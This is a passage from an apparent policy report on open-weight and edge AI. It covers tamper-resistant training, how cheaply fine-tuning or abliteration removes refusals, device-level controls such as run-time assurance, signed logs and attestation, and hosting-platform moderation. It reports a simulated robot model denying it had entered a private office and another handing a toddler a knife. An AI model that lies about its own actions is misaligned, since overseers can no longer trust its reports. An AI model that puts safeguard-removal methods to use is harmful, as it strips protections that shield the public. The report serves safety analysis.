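Filtering has to happen during training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Researchers have therefore tried to change finished models, either by removing dangerous knowledge (*unlearning*) or by making refusals hard to train away. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model against simulated attacks so that it learns to withstand them.

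Papers proposing such defences often reported that the defences survived thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile training steps or examples. But in independent re-tests, Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that TAR struggled to resist further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and put the greatest independently confirmed resistance at several hundred steps.

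The discrepancy arises partly because people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. A defence can hold against one form of training and fail when an attacker changes the data or the settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fairer by testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

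Hossain and colleagues rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. All 21 models failed, scoring above 0.74 after the worst attack, including the five whose developers had given them extra protection. The model protected with TAR did best of these five, with a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the same model without TAR. But even before any attack, its score on general knowledge had dropped from about 45% to 18%, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format but mostly because it got them wrong.

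They then applied seven defences to three models themselves and got similar results. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

The defences were more useful against mild attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short period of training on mostly harmless data, and adjusted a defence called Booster to suit, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, while another's fell only to 0.41. A company that trains a model on its own customer emails, including a few nasty ones, is in roughly this position. Such a defence might keep the company from weakening the safeguards by accident, though it would not stop a determined attacker.

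These tests covered safeguards based on refusal. Hossain and colleagues did not include filtering in the re-test that the other methods failed. The evidence for filtering comes mostly from its developers, as the evidence for TAR did in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers can test those models with attacks. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford also found independently that their filtered models were harder to retrain, with about ten times the resistance of a leading unlearning method.

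Developers of popular models have adopted very little of this. None of the ten language models in Casper and colleagues' survey came with any mention of tamper-resistant training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family, which includes a 235-billion-parameter model, as published without tamper-resistant safeguards. This is less negligent than it sounds, because the available methods do badly in re-tests.

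### What it costs to remove a safeguard

With enough data and training, someone can undo any safeguard in the weights, so its value depends on how much data, time and money that takes. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, undoing ordinary refusals takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Even thousands of steps of training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues.

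The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip. The filtered models withstood it, but the attacker in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could spend thousands of times as much. The *Deep Ignorance* results therefore don't show that filtering would stop the kind of attacker OpenAI was worried about.

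O'Brien and colleagues think data may be a greater obstacle for an attacker than computing. The collection of documents and test questions they drew on cost its makers more than $200,000, and it covers fairly harmless biology. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble suitable material. Dangerous material would be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

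Once somebody has paid to remove a safeguard and uploaded the altered model, others can use it without paying that expense again. People already do this with refusals. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models trained specifically to disable safeguards. A developer should therefore ask what removal would cost the first person willing to share the result, rather than what it would cost a typical criminal.

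People may be somewhat less likely to share a model whose filtered knowledge has been restored than one whose refusals have been removed. Many people remove refusals because they find them annoying, and they willingly publish the resulting models. Someone who has spent a great deal of money and expert time teaching a model to help with a biological weapon would have good reason to keep it secret.

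## Controls on the device: limits, local records, locks and signed updates

The maker of a phone, vehicle or robot can also build controls into the device, outside the model's weights. These controls let an offline device stop a dangerous action, keep trustworthy records, reject a forged update or shut down when its permission to run expires. Each control partly replaces a power that the provider of a hosted model would have, but how well it does so depends a great deal on the device's owner.

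In a hypothetical case, a polar research station uses a driverless vehicle to carry fuel and food between its buildings. A model on board takes instructions from the staff, plans a route and drives. A storm then cuts the station's satellite link for 30 days. On day 5, the vehicle's maker discovers that the model sometimes mistakes a person in white clothing for drifting snow and drives on. The maker prepares a fix the same day but can't send it to the station.

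### Live monitoring on board

The vehicle could carry a guard model that checks each planned action before the vehicle takes it. The guard has to share the on-board computer with the driving model and run quickly, so the maker would probably choose a small model, and small models tend to be worse at recognising danger.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge physical danger, using 319 written scenarios based on US hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The researchers asked each model which injury was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5, and the even smaller GPT-5-nano scored 5% lower. Both were also 17% to 19% worse than GPT-5 at telling whether an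 injury would be severe.

A vehicle's guard would have to work from video, and even the large models were less accurate with video than with text. Accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. These models are more than a year old, and current small models are probably better. In a related test, every model, large or small, did better with more time to reason. But a vehicle moving at 4 metres a second travels 8 metres if its guard reasons for two seconds.

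A robot can lose this kind of supervision when it goes offline. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, for example, runs on the robot itself and turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Parada recommends the original 2025 version for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity". But according to the same announcement, Google handles semantic safety (whether an instruction is safe to carry out) through its Live API, an online service.

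The model card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends that robot builders add a separate reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers that avoid collisions, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. Google's own reasoning model is available through an API, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so an offline robot would need a different one. Google's model detects when people come too close and brings the robot to a safe stop, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026).

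Google does not present stopping for people as a dependable safeguard, even with a connection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes it as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The reasoning model's terms also forbid safety-critical uses, including transport.

If a device has no guard, refusals by the model controlling it would not make up for that. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which researchers asked three models controlling real robot arms to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those were one model refusing one task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models which behaved well in written scenarios did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in the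 same situations, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance doesn't require any AI model to recognise danger. Engineers pair the complex controller with a much simpler one whose behaviour they can verify. In the most common design, called Simplex, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

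1. The model proposes a movement.
2. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after that movement.
3. If it could, the movement goes ahead.
4. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over until the machine is safe again.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow under a backup controller and switches to that controller when necessary. Other systems gradually adjust the main controller's command instead of replacing it.

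For the polar vehicle, the simple controller could just brake. Suppose that the vehicle travels at 4 metres a second, takes a quarter of a second to react and then loses 2 metres a second of speed every second. Its stopping distance is

4 × 0.25 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 5 metres.

The monitor therefore has to brake while an obstacle is still at least 5 metres ahead, or further if the obstacle is moving towards the vehicle. A laser sensor can measure the distance without identifying the obstacle, so the vehicle would brake for a person in white even if the model had labelled them as snow. However, the vehicle will also sometimes brake for drifting snow.

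On ice, where the vehicle might slow by only 1 metre per second each second, it would need 9 metres. If the maker can't tell where there will be ice, it has to assume 9 metres everywhere, and the vehicle will stop needlessly on bare ground. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this problem for mobile robots. It works out the safe limits for current conditions while the robot is running, and chooses between several backup controllers. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate examples.

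The safe limits depend on work done before deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how testing supplies the known failures and warning thresholds, and verification supplies the safety rules. If nobody tested the vehicle on a particular kind of ice, its limits may be wrong, and any error will remain until someone installs new limits.

Run-time assurance could also make updates easier. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, the maker can replace the driving model without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this the promise of the design, but warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions needed to achieve it. A maker therefore needs to check that its argument doesn't rely on how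 the old model behaved, such as its usual speeds.

Braking also doesn't help when a vehicle drives smoothly to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly covers collisions, road limits and whether a manoeuvre is possible. It adds checks on whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The polar vehicle needs a check like this to avoid running out of power halfway to an outlying hut.

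*GARV* (2026) checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. It uses a map, a description of what each action does and a set of safety rules to examine the routes that the plan allows. It returns either a certificate or a route that breaks the rules, and in some cases it can find the most efficient safe version of the plan. The certificate is valid only for the map, so it doesn't cover hazards that appeared after the map was made, such as a new crevasse.

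Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* proposes a similar gate for models that operate other software. A "mediator" outside the model applies fixed rules about which actions the model may take, with what settings and how often, and releases passwords only for approved actions. At the polar station, a mediator could limit the model to unlocking the fuel store twice a day. Some permitted actions may still be harmful, so Microsoft also recommends independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe where the consequences are serious or irreversible.

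### Logs that reveal tampering

During the month offline, the vehicle can keep the records that its maker would otherwise collect. In its July 2026 guidance on edge AI, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to record errors, the model's confidence levels and the actions the model takes by itself. It says devices should sign these logs and store them until they can send them. The Centre also asks for tamper-resistant logs of human interventions, which would show whether a person or the model was in control at the time of an accident.

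Suppose that on day 12 the monitor brakes for a mechanic whom the model has labelled as snow, and somebody at the station deletes the log entry to hide the incident. A *hash chain* makes the deletion detectable. A hash function turns text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the device calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on every earlier entry.

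In a toy version, a three-digit number represents the text of each entry, and the starting fingerprint is 500. For each new entry, the device multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8: vehicle delivers fuel | 214 | 7 × 500 + 214 = 3,714 | 714 |
| Day 12: monitor brakes for a person | 385 | 7 × 714 + 385 = 5,383 | 383 |
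| Day 20: staff replace a battery | 126 | 7 × 383 + 126 = 2,807 | 807 |

If someone deletes the entry for day 12, an investigator who recalculates the fingerprint for day 20 gets 124 (from 7 × 714 + 126 = 5,124). The stored fingerprint is 807, so somebody has altered the log. A forger could easily invent a false entry that fits this toy chain, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

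A forger who controls the whole log could instead replace 807 with 124, or delete the last entry, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. A protected chip in the vehicle can expose either change by storing the latest fingerprint and a count of entries that only goes up. When the link returns, the maker has the chip sign both values. They show three entries and a latest fingerprint of 807, which doesn't match the altered log.

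The chain can't restore a deleted entry, so the device should keep a second copy somewhere hard to reach. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the device wrote it. If someone covers the camera, for example, the log will contain an authentic record of a dark picture. For the same reason, the log should come from the sensors and motors instead of the model's own account. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

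Storage is the main practical limit. Video at 2 megabits a second would fill about 650 gigabytes in 30 days, so the maker might keep only the minute before and the minute after each emergency stop. It would then have good evidence about the incident on day 12, but might have none about a person the vehicle narrowly missed without braking.

### Signed updates

When the link returns on day 30, the vehicle can download the corrected model. Before loading the file, it has to check that the file comes from the maker, since an attacker who could install a different model would control the vehicle. The maker signs each release with a secret key, and the vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key. This also works for a file on a memory stick, so a supply plane that reached the station on day 15 could bring the fix two weeks before the link returned.

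The faulty version has a valid signature too, so an attacker could try to reinstall it. The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, protects against this kind of rollback by numbering the signed lists that describe each release. A device remembers the highest number it has accepted and rejects lower ones. The lists also have expiry dates, so an attacker who blocks new releases can't pass off an old list as current for long. The maker divides the signing among several keys and can keep the most important ones offline, where they are harder to steal.

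Uptane adapts this design to vehicles. One server holds the signed list of all approved software, and a second sends each vehicle a list of what to install, based on the vehicle's report of what it already has. The vehicle installs a file only if both servers list it, so someone who breaks into the second server can't add a model of their own.

Rollback protection can be inconvenient in an emergency. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in 2025 by going back to an earlier version, but devices with this protection would reject an older version. The maker would have to reissue the old model under a higher version number.

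A signature shows only who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If an attacker has tampered with the maker's build system, the maker may sign a corrupted model without noticing. Microsoft therefore recommends that devices also check evidence of how and where the maker built each file. These checks don't protect the station between day 5 and the arrival of the fix, because a device can verify an update only after receiving it.

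### Locks and expiring licences

A maker can't order an offline device to stop, but it can design the device to run only with recent permission. This relies on remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software and model a device is running. For the vehicle, it could work as follows:

1. The maker installs the model's weights in encrypted form.
2. When the vehicle starts, a protected chip takes fingerprints of the software that loads.
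3. The maker's server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
4. If the fingerprints match an approved version, the server sends a key that lets this vehicle decrypt the weights.
5. The key expires after a set time unless the vehicle passes the check again.

Microsoft describes releasing weights in this way as "a renewable lease". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises makers to tie a model's encryption to a single device where they can, so that a copied file is useless elsewhere. When a device is retired, destroying the key makes its model unreadable.

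Attestation shows which model is running, but not whether it behaves well. The polar vehicle would pass the check on day 4 with the fault already present, because nobody had yet found it. Microsoft also notes that this kind of hardware protection does not limit what a model does with its legitimate access, for example after someone has secretly given it a malicious instruction.

It is difficult to decide how long the licence should last, because a short licence limits how long a faulty model can run but may also disable a good one when people need it. Suppose the vehicle renewed its licence just before the link failed, and the maker finds the fault on day 5 and withdraws the model.

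| Length of licence | Days the vehicle runs after the withdrawal | Days without the vehicle that month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 | 23 |
| 14 days | 9 | 16 |
| 30 days | 25 | 0 |

In this month the 7-day licence looks best, because it prevents 23 days of driving with a known fault. But it also stops the vehicle after 7 days in months when nothing is wrong. If the maker withdraws the model in one of every 50 months when the licence runs out, the station loses the vehicle for 1,150 days (23 in each month) to avoid 23 days of driving with the fault. The 7-day licence is therefore better than the 30-day one only if a day of driving with the fault is more than 50 times as bad as a day without the vehicle. That may be true if the fault could kill someone, but losing a vehicle that carries heating fuel could also be fatal.

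Run-time assurance makes a longer licence easier to justify, because a vehicle that brakes reliably for people does less harm when its model is faulty. The maker can also make expiry less drastic. When the licence ends, staff could still drive the vehicle by hand at walking pace, with the simple controller detecting obstacles. Or the licence could end sooner for driving among people than for hauling fuel across empty ground. A renewal code can be short enough to read out over a radio, so the station might not need its satellite link to get one.

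Expiry dates also need a trustworthy clock, or the owner can extend a licence by setting the date back. They make owners dependent on the maker, and many people choose local models to avoid that dependence. Sokhansanj lists protection from price rises, restrictions and discontinued services among the benefits of running a model locally. An owner whose licence expires would lose that protection, and if the maker went bankrupt, every vehicle it had sold could stop within weeks.

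### Cooperative and hostile owners

The polar station's staff want the vehicle to brake for them, so they have reason to keep its sensors clear, install fixes promptly and send in the logs. Even if one employee tries to hide an incident, the others have an interest in finding out. When owners are this cooperative, the controls mainly have to handle mistakes, breakdowns and outside attackers, which they can do well.

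An owner who wants to misuse the device, and can take it apart, has many more options.

| Control | What a hostile owner could do |
|---|---|
| Guard model or mediator | Remove it, or replace it with one that approves everything |
| Run-time assurance | Disconnect the simple controller, or give the monitor false sensor readings |
| Hash-chained log | Cover the sensors, destroy the device or never send the log |
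| Signed updates | Stay offline and keep the old version |
| Attestation and expiring keys | Tamper with the clock, or extract the key or the decrypted weights |

Attestation makes some of these attacks harder. If the guard model and the monitor are part of the software that the chip checks, an owner who removes them will fail the next check and lose the model when the key expires. But an owner can cover a camera or stay offline for the length of the licence without changing any software.

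A hostile owner has to break the lock to run the model indefinitely. Microsoft warns that without full hardware protection, someone who controls the machine may be able to read the decrypted weights, for instance as they pass to the graphics chip. Better hardware prevents some of these attacks, but Microsoft still calls for physical controls against attacks that software measurements don't detect. Few vehicle owners have the skill or equipment to extract secrets from a well-protected chip, but an intelligence agency might. If the agency or anyone else published the weights, others could run the model without breaking the lock.

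None of these controls can be enforced on a model whose weights anyone can download. An attestation lock depends on withholding the key that decrypts the weights, and open weights are already readable. Users can run them on ordinary hardware without an attestation chip, leave out any guard and ignore every update.

Owners can still choose to put these controls around an open-weight model, though the protection would last only as long as they wanted it. The station could run such a model in its vehicle with the same brakes and the same log, which would protect it about as well from the model's mistakes. Sokhansanj proposes configurable safe computing environments for local AI, which would let other owners do the same.

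### Refusing to deploy on edge hardware

A developer that doesn't trust these controls can keep its model off edge hardware. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War covers cloud deployment only. This restriction matters because the contract allows all lawful uses and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the cloud-only arrangement still rules out fully autonomous weapons, as these "would require edge deployment".

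That argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable link, which could in principle receive instructions from a model in the cloud. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers and security-cleared staff to notice this use, though it could still cut off the service.

Google offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 only to selected testers, which is more cautious than a general release. It tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, measuring collision rates, quality of movement and how the model handled unfamiliar situations. It treats the risks of robots that move around as outside the model's current scope. The model card does not describe any arrangement for collecting logs, or for correcting or withdrawing copies of the model. These omissions are less serious while access is limited, but they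 would matter much more if Google sold the model widely.

A developer that refuses edge deployment keeps its powers over its own model, but it can't reliably serve places with unreliable connections. The polar station couldn't use a cloud-only model to drive its vehicle during the storm. It would have to go without or find another supplier, and so would an army that wanted a model for drones. Refusal therefore prevents the most harm when the developer's model is much better than anything the customer could download.

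## Defences outside the model: hosting platforms, screening and faster repair

Someone who wants to do harm with a downloaded model has to get it from somewhere, and may also need to buy materials or find a system with an unrepaired flaw. Hosting platforms, suppliers and software maintainers can therefore prevent some harm without any access to the running model.

### Removing models from hosting platforms

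Hugging Face can delete models from its platform, but it has left up most of those with their safeguards removed. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) uses tags such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" to count more than 6,500 such models there in July 2026. Abliteration means editing a model's weights to suppress the internal pattern that produces refusals. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

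Deciding which of these models to remove is difficult because a novelist or a security tester may want one that never refuses. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 published applications that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Hugging Face also has a great many models to check, and Casper and colleagues note that hosting platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules.

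Deleting a model leaves its copies in place. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Compressed versions usually come from someone other than the original's maker, so a platform that deletes an original still has to find them, and some will be on other sites.

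However, three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. A platform would remove far more models by acting against those accounts than by targeting the makers of originals, most of whom have published only one. One of the three accounts, which had 936 compressed versions, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data.

New ones could replace the deleted models fairly quickly. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 new original altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the months that followed. Anyone who has the official version of a model can use the tool on it, so deleting altered copies does little to stop people from making more.

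Removing a model from a popular catalogue may do more to stop people who want something ready-made. 10a Labs found that growth in applications followed the models' ease of installation more closely than their number. Of the applications, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own catalogue, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that such removals would reduce casual use.

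One platform's ban can also be undermined when another platform hosts the banned models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which users had been using to make pornography of those people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to copy the models to Hugging Face. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to some of these models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

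Even incomplete removal helps with this kind of abuse, because the harm grows with the number of people who have the model. If half the people looking for a copy give up, there will be fewer victims. Removal does much less against a biological attack, where one determined person with one copy may be enough.

### Gates and licences

A platform can also gate a model, so that people have to give information or accept terms before they download it. On Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), they often only have to share a username and an email address. That won't deter a criminal, who can use a false name or get a copy from someone else. But gating gives the developer a list of people to contact when it finds a fault, which would help it reach users who might otherwise never hear about a corrected version.

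Some developers use the licence to forbid particular uses, such as surveillance. This can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, if it knows about the restriction. But whoever publishes an altered model has to restate the terms, and many don't. Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found that evidence of use restrictions halves with every 1.31 steps of derivation. At that rate, 59% of the evidence remains after one alteration and 20% after three successive alterations. Beyond seven steps, at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to determine which restrictions apply.

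Restrictions are lost even more often when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) finds that licences written to prohibit particular uses of AI are kept only 4.2% of the time at this step. It recommends that rights holders who need compliance also use contracts or gated access. Many models never had such restrictions, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 do not allow for them, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

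### Tracing where a model came from

If a publisher doesn't disclose a model's history, investigators can sometimes recover it from the weights. Before releasing a model, a developer can add a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that identifies it. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression, further training or merging with another model.

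*Heritage inference* needs no preparation by the developer. Investigators compare the weights of two models to see whether they are related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model from the same family to find out which of the two came first.

Suppose each model had only two weights, so that it could be plotted as a point. The original is at (0, 0), and two developers have trained it further, moving it to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the original to the other two models are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the model at (1, 0), both of the others lie partly back towards where its further training started, so the cosine is higher, about 0.71. The model with the lowest cosine is probably the parent.

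Real models have billions of weights, but the same pattern usually appears. Li and colleagues tested 176 language models from 16 families and correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of pairs. They took the correct answers from the publishers' own descriptions, and their method assumes that investigators already know which models belong to the family. Casper and colleagues list harder cases for heritage inference in general, including models merged from several parents and models whose origin has been deliberately hidden.

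Information about a model's heritage is most useful for dealing with accidental faults. If a developer finds a fault in an open-weight model, heritage inference could help a hosting platform find the descendants that may have inherited it and put a warning on each. A court could also use the results as evidence in a licence dispute. But investigators need the weights to compare, and a criminal who keeps a model on a private machine won't supply them. Even if investigators identify the model, they have no way to stop it.

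### Screening DNA orders and checking computing customers

Some attacks require supplies that the attacker can't download. To build a virus from a model's instructions, for example, an attacker may have to order DNA. The manufacturer can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. These checks work equally well whether the instructions came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. The manufacturer can also update its list of dangerous sequences at any time.

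Screening DNA orders is effective only if nearly every company does it. If 19 out of 20 companies screened perfectly, an attacker who tried one after another would still eventually reach the twentieth. Companies could make repeated attempts riskier by reporting suspicious orders to one another or to the police. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to screening, but its rules don't bind other companies. Screening also can't stop someone who makes the DNA in their own laboratory or uses a poison that doesn't require any.

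Companies that rent out computers could likewise check their customers' identities and turn away suspicious customers. This would matter most for the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Tse and colleagues argue that the hardware and skill these models require concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. But a well-resourced group may own its hardware, and a criminal can rent computers with stolen credentials or from a company that doesn't check. A company can also know who a customer is without knowing what the customer's model is doing.

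Such checks also become less effective as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier (summarised on its *Open-weight models* page). Checks on rented computers might therefore delay access to a given ability by about a year. Many misusers don't need the largest models. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the repositories had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop.

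*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes going further and building controls into computing hardware, because chips are physical objects that governments can inspect. It acknowledges that governments could use such controls for censorship, so it calls for expiry dates, agreement from several countries before anyone activates the controls, and public records of their use.

### How long defenders have to prepare

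Software maintainers can repair the flaws that an attacker would use, and it helps to start before attackers have a model that can find them. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives maintainers time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

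The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months in its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The longer figures come from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

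Only defenders who get the closed model when it first appears, as Project Glasswing's first partners did, can use all of this time. Repairs can take much less time than the lag, but attackers can also be fast.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model catches up with the best closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) or 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| A Firefox security fix goes from public source code to a release | 19 days (median of the fixes studied) |
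| A Windows fix reaches 90% of the devices on Microsoft's Autopatch service | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview turns public Firefox fixes into working attacks | Just under an hour for the first, about 12 hours for all eight |

The last three rows come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026). A well-staffed project can fix many bugs in six months. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The small number of open-source repairs under Project Glasswing suggests that six months is too short for many volunteer projects.

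Releasing a fix for a flaw also helps attackers find it. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Building an attack this way used to take specialists days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks for eight of them. It also built eight working attacks from 21 Windows fixes, without the source code, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests ran on one component, not the full browser, and a real attacker would still have to find victims and avoid detection.

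A downloadable model can now do similar work. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have to click once. Defenders therefore have no preparation time left for this kind of attack. Each time a fix is published, people have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals.

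Mozilla has responded by issuing small updates about weekly instead of monthly. That helps people whose browsers update themselves, but a hospital scanner or factory controller may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Xiao and colleagues recommend preventing whole classes of flaws as well, for example by rewriting important programs in languages that rule out common memory errors.

The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking is also a poor guide to the time available for DNA screening. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. New legal duties can take much longer than seven months to take effect. The proposed delay to most of the EU's high-risk duties alone is more than twice as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the hacking lag.

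### Whether open weights help defenders enough

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models too. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights make defenders less dependent on a few providers. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2 when US models' safeguards hindered its work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Thinking Machines cites the team that won a US government contest for automated software repair after training a model specifically to find and fix flaws. Researchers have also learned by studying open weights how easily a model's refusals can be removed.

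Attackers and defenders value the same open models for similar reasons. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that one security company recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easy it was to get round its safeguards. Low prices also help both sides. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for closed models that performed about as well or better.

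The disagreement is partly about what attackers and defenders could each do without open weights. Defenders with a good reason can often get access to a hosted model, and the provider can relax its filters for people it has vetted, while attackers risk a ban. If hosted access worked well for every defender, publishing the weights would help attackers more than defenders. Hugging Face's experience is evidence that hosted access doesn't yet work that well, though providers could fix much of the problem by approving security teams before an emergency.

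*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closing access would move the danger to places where it is harder to see and govern. This is a strong argument against one country closing access alone, since attackers could use models from elsewhere. It is weaker for a model that would be the first of its kind to become public, because attackers would have no equivalent to use instead.

Whether defenders benefit more than attackers also depends on how fast they can act on what a model finds. Where one company controls the software and updates it automatically, openness plausibly helps defence. An open-weight model may find just as many flaws in an old medical device or a volunteer's neglected code, but attackers can use those flaws long before anyone repairs them. The case for openness is weaker still in biology, because people must still test, manufacture and administer any vaccine a model suggests.
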